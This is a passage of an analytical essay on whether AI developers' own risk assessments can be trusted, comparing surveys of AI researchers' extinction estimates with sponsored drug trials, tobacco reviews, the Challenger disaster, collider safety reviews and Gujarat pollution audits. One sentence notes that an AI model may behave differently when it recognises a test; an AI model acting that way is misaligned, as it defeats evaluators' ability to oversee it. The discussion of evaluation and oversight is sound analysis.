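The clearest sign that technical researchers worry less is a survey of about 550 people that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran between 2012 and 2014. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports that people in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, at around 20%, while people in ordinary technical AI research put it at around 7%. But philosophers who already fear AI have more reason to study its risks, so selection may have raised the first group's estimate as well as lowered the second's.

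Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) compared the views of AI researchers in industry and academia in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they wrote to people who had published the year before at six leading AI conferences and journals, offering $50 for a response. They reached 18,459 working addresses and got 2,778 responses, or 15%. One question asked for the probability of future AI advances "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% in both groups.

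Respondents also estimated how good or bad the long-run result would be, assuming that machines eventually outperform people at every task. Researchers in industry thought an extremely good outcome slightly more likely than academics did (a median of 12.75% against 10%), but both groups gave a median of 5% to an extremely bad one.

This is evidence, though not decisive, against the idea that working for a company makes researchers much more complacent. Answers tend to fall on round numbers, so two groups can share a median of 5% even if one contains many more people who say 1% or 50%. The mean across the whole sample was 16.2%, which reflects how many people answered far above the median. "Industry" is also an imprecise proxy for developers, since it would include a company researcher who improves photo search but exclude academics who help to build advanced systems. Answers differed more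 by where respondents had studied than by their employer, with a median of 10% among those with undergraduate degrees from Asia.

AI Impacts published its next survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. It invited 19,874 people who had published at the same six venues, received 2,052 responses (10%) and analysed 1,580 of them. Portfolio.hu reports that the median answer to the general extinction question doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. A modest change in opinion can move a median from one round number to the next, so the doubling probably exaggerates how much researchers' views shifted. Portfolio.hu does not break down the results by industry and academia.

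Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, did separate the two, though with far fewer people. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% responded. His 111 respondents included 73 academics, 18 people in industry and 10 AI safety researchers. He had them rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) rather than give probabilities. The average rating for "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" was 3.57 in industry, 3.27 among academics and 1.57 among safety researchers.

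Only 18 people were in industry, so chance would often produce a difference of 0.3 between them and the academics. Field also found that 36% of those in industry wanted AGI as fast as possible, against 23% of academics, but the industry percentages are consistent with only 14 answers, in which case the 36% would be five people. The industry group disagreed most firmly with the claim that safety work slows progress and wastes time.

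The safety researchers' rating is too far below the others to be due to chance. But most of them came from a single AI safety fellowship, which also funded the survey, and people who think the risk is overstated seldom apply to such fellowships. Field found that people who knew technical terms from the safety literature were less likely to call the risks overstated, and suggested that some scepticism comes from not having read it. The correlation was weak, no stronger than -0.23 for any one term, and people may read the literature because they are already worried.

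Results from a larger sample are more mixed. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a mid-2024 survey of researchers who had published AI papers, with 4,260 usable responses and a response rate of 7.6%. Researchers in firms were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, which fits the suspicion that builders play down danger. But they were also more likely to name hype (7% against 4%) or job losses (9% against 7%) as their greatest worry, neither of which reflects well on their employers.

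The most telling question was whether companies should need creators' explicit permission to train models on their work, because developers use enormous amounts of other people's writing and pictures and would rather not have to ask. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 43% of researchers in industry thought permission should be required, compared with 47% of academics, which was not a significant difference. Many of the industry researchers' firms presumably train no large models, so this does not show what researchers at leading developers think. But it is some evidence that people don't automatically adopt the view that would profit their industry.

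Only 3% of O'Donovan's respondents named existential risk when asked what one thing worried them most. This is compatible with AI Impacts' figures, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, and Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Both surveys found considerable concern, but neither is known to have compared builders with others.

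### The people the surveys miss

The researchers whose views matter most here, those at the companies building the most capable systems, are probably underrepresented. AI Impacts finds its respondents through published papers, and its researchers warned in 2026 that these companies now publish less at the venues it draws on. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in the journal version of the 2023 survey, found that most groups had responded at similar rates, but even a good response rate can't make up for leaving out researchers who weren't invited because they had published nothing.

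One survey did go to people at leading developers. In May 2021, a MIRI researcher sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, at OpenAI, DeepMind and several universities and non-profits, and 44 of them (38%) responded. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, first because humanity had done too little technical safety research, and second because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%, respectively. Both questions cover more than extinction, so these numbers are not comparable with AI Impacts' 5%.

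He plotted the answers by employer but calculated no averages for each, and only 27 people said where they worked. None of them named DeepMind. He had also sought answers only from people who researched long-term AI topics, so the results could at best compare safety researchers at OpenAI with safety researchers elsewhere, and they don't cover the engineers who make the models more capable. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke and colleagues, 2021) had a better response rate, with 75 replies from 135 researchers, but the organisations it lists include no company building frontier models.

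Public statements by current and former AI company staff show that some people who build AI fear it. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, has put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, and that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has put the chance of extinction at about 50%. Such statements don't show what a typical colleague thinks, because people who choose to announce an estimate may well be more worried than those who keep quiet.

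### The surveyors have interests too

The people who survey AI builders face the same suspicion as the builders. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has supported work on existential risk from AI, paid for the 2023 survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported complaints that AI Impacts' funding from effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat to humanity's survival, had influenced its questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions, because some required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything, which not every researcher believes. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction.

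Grace replied that it was probably hard for her group to avoid criticism for being effective altruists. She said she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to wipe out humanity, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people think. She also thought there should be at least one survey of whether AI researchers consider existential risk a concern.

Dietterich's objection does not apply to the main extinction question, which made no assumption about such machines and still produced a median of 5%. Van Erven's complaint about vagueness is harder to dismiss. When Grace and colleagues asked a separate group about extinction caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, the median was 10%, even though this cannot be more likely than AI causing extinction in any way. They also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential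 risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on the wording. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight. The comparison between industry and academia is more reliable because both groups answered the same questions, and wording that raised everyone's answers equally would not hide a difference between them.

The critics also have views of their own. O'Donovan and colleagues fault AI Impacts for its framing and its focus on existential risk, then present their own 3% figure as a corrective to AI safety researchers' attention to speculative dangers. The MIRI researcher who ran the 2021 survey was known to think the risk was high, and he warned that this might have influenced the answers. But he had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would put the chance of a disaster from unsolved safety problems above 10%. On the survey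 question closest to that prediction, 11 of the 19 relevant respondents (58%) did so, and he publicly reported that his prediction had been wrong.

### Telling the explanations apart

A single survey can't separate selection from what happens to people after they start building AI. Researchers would have to survey the same people over time. If doctoral students who later join AI companies already worry less than their classmates, and the gap doesn't grow afterwards, selection is enough to explain it. If the gap appears only after they join, they may have learned something reassuring, or their stake in the company may have affected their judgement.

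It would help to survey AI developers again after they have left their companies and sold their shares. Views based on knowledge should mostly persist, while those that depended on wanting the company to succeed should weaken. Worried employees may be the most likely to leave, so surveyors should compare each person's answers with their own earlier answers, not with those of colleagues who stayed.

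Surveyors could also ask for predictions they can check. The Forecasting Research Institute asks AI experts, experienced forecasters and the public for specific predictions about AI and later scores them, according to a Bloomberg article carried by the Greek site Insider.gr in 2026. Track records are little help in judging predictions of catastrophe, so a surveyor could instead ask how many serious security incidents a company's models will cause next year. If employees know more than outsiders, their predictions should be more accurate. If wishful thinking affects them, they should tend to predict too few incidents, especially for their own employer's models.

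Such a survey would have to be much larger than Field's. With risk estimates as spread out as those in the 2023 survey, it would need about 330 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in the averages. Many respondents would have to come from the leading developers, and they would need good reason to believe that their employers would never see their answers.

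## Sponsored and in-house assessments in medicine, spaceflight and physics

Without such a survey, the best evidence on how interests affect assessments comes from outside AI. Medicine has the most evidence, because companies and independent funders test similar products and researchers can compare their findings across thousands of trials.

### Company-funded trials

Cochrane, a network that specialises in combining medical evidence, published the review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* in 2017. It covered 75 papers, each comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Together, the papers examined more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

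Sponsored studies were 1.34 times as likely as others to reach an overall conclusion that favoured the product (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.51), and 1.27 times as likely to report that it worked. If 50 of every 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Cochrane graded the evidence on conclusions as low quality and the evidence on results as moderate. Only four papers compared findings about harms, too few to draw a useful conclusion.

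Cochrane found that company-sponsored studies did as well as others at assigning patients to treatments, following them up and avoiding selective reporting of outcomes. They did better at blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who gets which treatment. Cochrane concluded that the industry's bias does not show up in the standard quality checks.

This suggests that judging the argument is not enough. A reader who scored each paper on those checks without looking at the funder would have rated the sponsored papers at least as highly as the rest and missed whatever made them more favourable. The cause may be choices that a published paper doesn't reveal, such as comparing a company's drug with a weak rival or leaving a disappointing trial unpublished.

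Cochrane found that conclusions agreed with results less often in sponsored studies than in others (a ratio of 0.83). Readers could therefore have avoided part of the bias by studying the results and ignoring the authors' summary.

The higher rate of favourable conclusions does not prove bias by itself, because companies may mostly sponsor trials of products they have good reason to think will work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of the products independent researchers test work, and that the researchers favour 80% of those and 20% of the others. They will favour 50 products in 100, and 80% of their favourable conclusions will be right. Sponsored studies could favour 67 in 100 for either of two reasons. If companies test the same mixture but favour 90% of the products that work and 44% of those that don't, only 67% of their favourable conclusions will be right. If they are as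 accurate as the independent researchers but 78% of the products they test work, about 94% will be right. The same ratio of 1.34 could therefore be a reason to trust favourable sponsored conclusions either less or more than independent ones.

Cochrane's review says that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable findings. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2018), the journal version published a year later, says only that sponsored studies "have" them, which is all the ratio can support. The mismatch between sponsored studies' results and their conclusions is better evidence of bias, because testing better drugs would not make authors overstate their results.

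Some individual studies find no significant link between funding and conclusions. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, for example, found none in 67 trials of probiotics and similar additions to infant formula. Of the 40 industry trials, 32 (80%) were positive, compared with 7 of the 11 (64%) with a declared funder outside industry. The ratio of these rates, 1.26, is close to Cochrane's, but there were too few trials to distinguish the difference from chance.

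Openness about methods may not remove the gap. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 92% of trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor, compared with 80% of trials with mixed funding. Trials that made their full protocol available favoured the sponsor about as often as those that didn't (90% against 84%). However, only 50 trials withheld the protocol, and much-cited trials probably report favourable results more often than most.

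### Reviews of passive smoking

Companies testing better products can't explain favorable conclusions about passive smoking, because all reviews of the research assess the effects of the same smoke. *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews from 1980 to 1995 to test whether their conclusions were associated with their quality, their authors' affiliations or other features. Authors with ties to the tobacco industry were "88 times more likely" than others to conclude that passive smoking is not harmful, according to BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*.

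That figure is almost certainly a ratio of odds, which is larger than the ratio of the two groups' percentages. If 10% of the unaffiliated reviews called passive smoking harmless, odds 88 times as high would mean that about 91% of the affiliated ones did, or nine times as many. Differences in quality alone could produce a gap this large only if poor reviews were at least nine times as common among the affiliated authors.

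The reviewers all had much the same research available, but few reviewed it systematically, so most could choose which studies to discuss. A reader could have checked every study that such a review cited without learning what it had left out. Three quarters of the articles did not disclose their funding, so most readers could not have known to trust a sponsored review less.

Tobacco companies may also have sought out researchers who already doubted the danger, as the lawyer in Ballantyne's example seeks favourable experts. Either way, an interest can distort conclusions far more in one industry than in another. Yampolskiy compares AI developers with tobacco companies, which implies that their risk assessments deserve much less trust than a comparison with drug companies would suggest.

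### Managers and engineers at NASA

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up soon after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, and managers at 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

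Estimates for the main engines varied in much the same way. An independent consultant put the chance of failure at 1 or 2 in 100, and engineers at NASA's Marshall centre put it at 1 in 300. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, said 1 in 10,000, and NASA's management said 1 in 100,000. Rocketdyne's engineers presumably knew the engines best, yet their estimate was about 33 times lower than the Marshall engineers'.

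The shuttles flew 135 missions and NASA lost two of them, or about 1 in 68, which is close to the working engineers' estimate. Before *Challenger*, the managers could point to 24 successful missions, but this was poor evidence for their figure, because a shuttle with a 1% risk of loss on each flight would have had a 79% chance of completing 24 flights safely.

Feynman suggested two possible reasons for the managers' figure. They may have wanted to assure the government that NASA was perfect so that it would keep funding the agency, or they may have sincerely believed the figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. NASA argued in one document that because the shuttle carried people, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

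He also described how the standards slipped. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. On one flight, a ring had eroded to a depth of one-third of its radius. A test had shown that a ring would fail only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". But the designers had never intended the rings to erode at all, so Feynman thought any erosion was a warning.

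Something similar happened with cracks in the engines' turbine blades. The original rule was to certify a part for a given time only if two samples had run for twice as long without failing. Certifiers later allowed blades to run at full power for 1,375 seconds, even though they had first found cracks at that point. Some then argued that a crack was not a failure unless the blade broke. Feynman thought people found apparently logical reasons to change the rules because NASA's launch schedule left too little time for the engineering the original rules required.

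But Richard Feynman praised the way NASA checked the shuttle's software. A separate group took an adversarial attitude to the programmers and tested their work as a customer would. NASA treated any error found at that stage as very serious, and the group had found only about six unexpected ones. These checkers were part of the same programme, so an in-house assessment can be good if the assessors' job is to find faults and somebody has to act on them. Even so, managers had recently suggested cutting the tests as unnecessary so late in the shuttle's history.

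### Igniting the atmosphere

The closest parallel to an AI developer's self-assessment is a physicist's judgement of whether their own experiment could destroy the world. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the bomb, considered whether an explosion might start an unstoppable chain reaction in the air or the oceans. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the analysis in a laboratory report. The Cambridge physicist Kent (2003) considers it convincing in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. The three scientists found no reason to expect that fusing nitrogen nuclei would make neighbouring nuclei fuse too. They admitted a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way and recommended further work, but did not estimate the risk.

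In a 1959 magazine interview, Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project, reportedly said that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that calculation had put it slightly lower. Kent could not see how any calculation could have produced that figure. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, who had been central to the original work. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Readers of the interview had no way of knowing that the figure did not come from the analysis.

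Los Alamos was not always so reliable. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes the laboratory's 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test, which released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of the crew. The designers understood the physics and knew that the stakes were high, but they overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium, which turned out to be the main source of the bomb's energy.

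### The collider reviews

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory, near New York, was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. Some people feared it might produce a "strangelet", a speck of a hypothetical kind of matter. If strangelets existed, lasted long enough and had a negative charge, one might convert every nucleus it touched into the same matter, until the Earth was a dense ball about 100 metres in radius. Theory suggested each condition was unlikely.

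Brookhaven's director asked four physicists to review the danger. According to legal scholar Eric Johnson's *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), one of them, Frank Wilczek, had already told readers of *Scientific American* that a strangelet disaster was "not plausible". Another, Robert Jaffe, called the safety question absurd and said the director had taken it up because ignoring it would have damaged the laboratory's reputation. Three physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, made a separate assessment, but a delay at Brookhaven might also have held up a similar experiment that CERN was planning.

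Both groups concluded that RHIC was safe. Besides theory, they relied on the fact that similar collisions have occurred naturally for billions of years. Cosmic rays include heavy nuclei that strike the Moon at very high speed, so if such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon should be gone.

Kent showed that this argument is weaker than it seems. On the Brookhaven group's most cautious assumptions, if RHIC were almost certain to make a dangerous strangelet, cosmic rays would already have made about 10,000 of them on the Moon, so the Moon's survival rules that out. But if RHIC had a 1 in 10,000 chance of making one, cosmic rays would have made only one on the Moon on average, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of escaping. Its survival is therefore weak evidence against a 1 in 10,000 risk of destroying the Earth, which the Brookhaven group had called "a comfortable margin of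 error".

The CERN group's main limit was much lower, at 2 in 100 million over ten years. The group wrote that RHIC would be safe to run for 500 million years, but if the risk were at that limit, running it for that long would give about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. Kent also multiplied the limit by the world's population of six billion, which gives 120 expected deaths, and argued that no government would approve a collider that was certain to kill 120 people. Alvaro de Rújula, who led the CERN group, called this multiplication "absurd".

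Kent objected to saying that the upper limits on RHIC's risk were reassuring by themselves. He did not claim that RHIC was dangerous, and he accepted that the true risk was zero if current theory was right.

After Kent's criticism, the Brookhaven group removed the reassuring descriptions, said it would not try to decide what risk was acceptable, and stressed that it found the theoretical arguments sufficient. Kent thought this response was scientifically adequate. But the government had partly relied on the first version when it approved the experiments, and as far as he knew, nobody had asked it to reconsider. In April 2003, Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the uncorrected report. Johnson's earlier article, *The Black Hole Case* (2009), notes that the press, which had covered the reassurances, did not return to the story when the errors came out.

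The physicist Francesco Calogero criticised the reviews in 2000. Johnson reports that Calogero thought the chance of disaster "tiny" but found the physicists more concerned with public relations than with complete objectivity. He also noted that each group had found a serious weakness in the other's argument from cosmic rays. The physicists' shared interest in running such experiments had not stopped them from finding each other's mistakes. Although anyone who read both papers could see these mistakes, two physicists from outside the panels, Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson, wrote that concern about RHIC was fair and that the reviews had answered it decisively.

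The critics made mistakes too. Kent originally stated the Brookhaven limit as 1 in 5,000. Johnson later tried and failed to derive that figure, and in 2015 Kent corrected it to 1 in 10,000. His error had made the reviews look worse than they were. Not all of Kent's interests favored making them look worse, since CERN had helped to fund his work.

Johnson distinguishes two ways of seeing such a review. If assessing risk is just science, it seems irrelevant who does it as long as their methods are sound. If it is a decision on the public's behalf, assessors with a stake in the result should step aside, as a judge would from a case involving a company they partly own. The RHIC reviews involved both science and a decision for the public. Whether strangelets can have a negative charge is a question for physicists, but physics can't settle whether a 1 in 10,000 limit on the risk of destroying the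 Earth is comfortable. The Brookhaven group had to back down on this second question.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues made a more general objection. A report that puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion really gives the chance if its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

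Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of catastrophe is also 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the risk, making the total about a thousand times what the report claimed. The CERN group's case needed about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the case would have a 0.3% chance of containing an error, which is far larger than the risk it was meant to rule out.

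The RHIC argument had a flaw, which Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out after RHIC had been running for five years. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody can observe a planet on which they did not survive. They corrected for this and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year, which supports the argument's conclusion despite the flaw.

An assessor's interest in the result can make a flaw in the assessment more likely. Ord and colleagues warn that people who build a model with a desired answer in mind tend to reach it, whether they are advocates hoping to show safety or protestors hoping to show danger. If such an interest raised the chance of a serious flaw from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the overall risk in their example would rise about tenfold.

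The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN raised a similar fear about microscopic black holes. Giddings and Mangano gave three arguments against it, all of which would have to fail for there to be a danger. First, several physical theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once. Second, if they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep their electric charge, and if charged black holes were dangerous, those made by cosmic rays would already have shown it. Third, if the black holes were both stable and neutral, any that could destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. They concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

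Ord and colleagues praised this approach but did not think it settled the matter. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety case had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low. In a talk, Mangano mentioned probabilities below 1 in 10^40. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that such a small number means little, because the estimate is far more likely to be wrong than the disaster is to happen.

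Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. This answer works for pencils, but the LHC's risk still depends on a number that, as they admit, hardly anyone knows how to estimate. Their overall argument is a good reason to distrust tiny probabilities and ask for more checking, but it can't show that the LHC was too dangerous to run.

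They recommended that one team assess the risk objectively and another try to demonstrate a danger. Kent had already asked for such a devil's advocate in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*. Physicists normally ignore an idea that has only a 1% chance of being right, he wrote, but even a one-in-a-million chance of error is alarming when they are trying to rule out a global catastrophe.

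### What the absence of disaster shows

The bomb did not ignite the atmosphere and neither collider destroyed the Earth, but we can learn very little from this about how good the assessments were. If RHIC had carried a 1 in 10,000 risk, Kent's worst case, there would still have been a 99.99% chance of nothing happening. Its safe operation is therefore almost no help in judging whether the risk was that high or zero.

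The record counts against the belief that physicists overlook very large dangers in their own work. If the bomb and the two colliders had each carried a 50% chance of disaster, the world would have had only a one-in-eight chance of surviving all three. Even this inference is weaker than it looks, because people can look back only on experiments they survived.

Better evidence that the builders were right comes from their critics. Calogero thought the risk at RHIC was tiny, and Kent accepted that experts generally found the theoretical arguments convincing. A reader who disregarded the physicists because of their conflict of interest would probably have reached the wrong conclusion about RHIC, although their published argument did overstate how much the Moon's survival proved.

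### Where the comparisons with AI fail

Drug researchers can agree before a trial on what they will measure, such as how many patients are alive after five years, and compare the results with a control group. AI developers have no agreed measure of catastrophic risk and no control group. Cochrane could estimate the effect of sponsorship because thousands of trials had other sponsors, whereas for a new AI model the developer's assessment may be the only full one. Readers therefore can't use the ratio of 1.34 to decide how far to discount AI companies' assessments. If interests bias research most when authors interpret their results, as the mismatch between results and conclusions suggests, the effect in AI could well be larger.

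The shuttle engineers could work from a record of nearly 3,000 rocket flights, 121 of which had failed. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, so no failure rate can show whether AI developers resemble NASA's engineers or its managers. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares *Challenger* with AI, argues that this difference is only one of degree, because NASA had no large trials either and people who manage risks often have to rely on experts' contested judgements.

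The collider physicists had a well-tested theory and evidence from billions of years of natural collisions, so before switching the machine on they could explain why they expected no disaster. That explanation is much closer to a safety design than what AI developers usually offer, which is mostly tests of a finished system. An AI model may also behave differently because it recognises a test, a problem the physicists did not face with natural collisions.

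The probabilities also differ. *Big Bang, Low Bar* describes the claimed risks of disaster from AI as "very far from tiny". If a developer puts a risk at 10%, a small chance that its argument is flawed barely changes the estimate. The objection from Ord and colleagues matters more when a developer calls a risk "very low" and supports this with a long chain of claims, any of which might be wrong.

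The physicists also had less to gain. They had careers, reputations and an expensive machine at stake, but no product to sell. They also had to decide only once whether to switch the machine on, while AI companies, like NASA before each launch, must decide again with every release. AI companies often do so under pressure from competitors. Outsiders can at least compare what a developer counts as a failure now with what it counted as one a few models ago, to look for the drift that Feynman found.

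## Experiments on paid assessors and on disclosing conflicts of interest

Unlike surveys of AI researchers and comparisons of drug trials, experiments can rule out selection by randomly assigning which assessors have an interest in the result.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The largest such experiment studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court began requiring heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the state's pollution board.

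As safeguards, the rules barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the board strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, would have cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

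Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to change this arrangement for two years. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, carried on as before. The other half got new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
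- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

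Near the end of the second year, the engineers also checked some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. For soot and dust, the auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% above it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell just under the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. The auditors also reported fewer very clean plants than the engineers found, probably because writing down a passing number was cheaper than measuring.

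The engineers found that 56% of readings across all pollutants at these plants were within the limit, while the auditors reported about 85%. The new rules cut this gap from 29 percentage points to about 5.

If we assume that auditors never reported a legal reading as illegal, we can calculate from these figures how much a reader should have trusted their reports. Under the old rules, auditors passed about 65% of the readings that were really over the limit, so a pass should have lowered the reader's estimate of the chance that a reading was over the limit only from 44% to 34%. Under the new rules, they passed about 14% of the illegal readings, so a pass should have lowered that estimate from about 39% to 8%. The difference between the two sets of rules is about as large as the difference between the interested and independent assessors in the earlier worked example.

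Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Their readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show a plant within the limit when the plant was under the new rules. Since these were the same firms, the reform did more than attract more honest auditors. The comparison is less certain when limited to the readings that the engineers repeated, because there were far fewer of them.

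About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the others, mainly because of cleaner waste water. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution most, which makes sense because the board kept its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Part of the 0.21 difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

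The experiment can't show how much of the false reporting was due to plants choosing and paying their auditors, because every plant under the new rules got all of the changes. Duflo and colleagues thought the changes depended on each other. For example, a plant could still bribe an assigned auditor if nobody checked the readings, and checks would do little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to find work. The best evidence about a single change is that reported pollution at these plants jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay. This evidence is weaker than the rest because the researchers did not randomise the timing.

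Gujarat's auditors were also mostly making numbers up, so they knew they were being dishonest. The experiment therefore provides strong evidence about dishonest assessors but little about sincere ones who are biased.

### Paying advisers to be accurate

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether people can set a bias aside when they are paid to. They put 112 people into groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each side. Everyone read the same information about a company called E-Settle, and the buyer and seller then negotiated its price with their agents' advice. Each agent also gave the experimenters a valuation that neither the buyer nor the seller would see. Agents earned an extra $3 if this valuation was within $3 million of the $14 million estimated by a panel of accounting and finance professors.

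The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents knew their roles had affected their valuations, but not by how much. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but the valuations were $4.2 million below the professors' figure. In a similar experiment with another 112 people, agents could bet that their valuations were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure. 57% of them took the bet, but only 25% were that close.

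These agents had every reason to give an honest private answer, and apparently thought they were giving one. Citing earlier research on bargaining by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and others, Moore and colleagues suggest that people who first take in evidence from one side may be unable to view it neutrally afterward. If this is right, an AI company's employees could give biased answers about risk even in an anonymous survey that rewarded accuracy.

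Some agents in the first of these experiments received a flat fee, some shared in their client's gains, and others hoped that the client would give them more business. How they were paid made no significant difference to their private valuations. Moore and colleagues concluded that answering to a client had influenced the agents more than money had. However, there were only about nine agents for each combination of role and payment, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of money. The results do show that people can become biased with no financial stake in the conclusion, so an AI company could not guarantee unbiased assessors simply by choosing employees who own no shares.

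Getting to know the client made no clear difference either. Agents who never met their clients had an average bias of $1.4 million, compared with $3.5 million for the rest, but this difference could have been due to chance.

The agents were members of the public, many of them probably students, and experienced professionals might do better. Moore and colleagues also gave 139 auditors from a large accounting firm five cases in which the accounting rules left room for judgement. They asked half the auditors to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, and those working for the investor 21%. The difference is modest, but the auditors had no real client paying them. They also had reason to be on guard against bias, because they had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence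 and bias" and had recently come from Arthur Andersen, a firm that had shut down after a criminal conviction.

Rewarding accuracy seems to have worked in Gujarat but not in these experiments, perhaps partly because the rewards here were much smaller. But a reward also can't do much about errors people don't notice, though it can stop them from reporting what they know to be false. Gujarat's auditors could improve simply by taking the measurements and reporting them, while the agents had no way to measure what E-Settle was worth.

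People also seem to be biased about which rules they need. Carnegie Mellon University describes research by Loewenstein's team that found motivated bias in how physicians and financial planners judge rules on their own conflicts of interest. Loewenstein said he got the idea when he heard objections to a hospital's new policy and wondered if they would seem as ridiculous in a different field. This is a reason to be cautious about AI developers' safety frameworks, because the companies write these rules for themselves.

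### Telling people about the conflict

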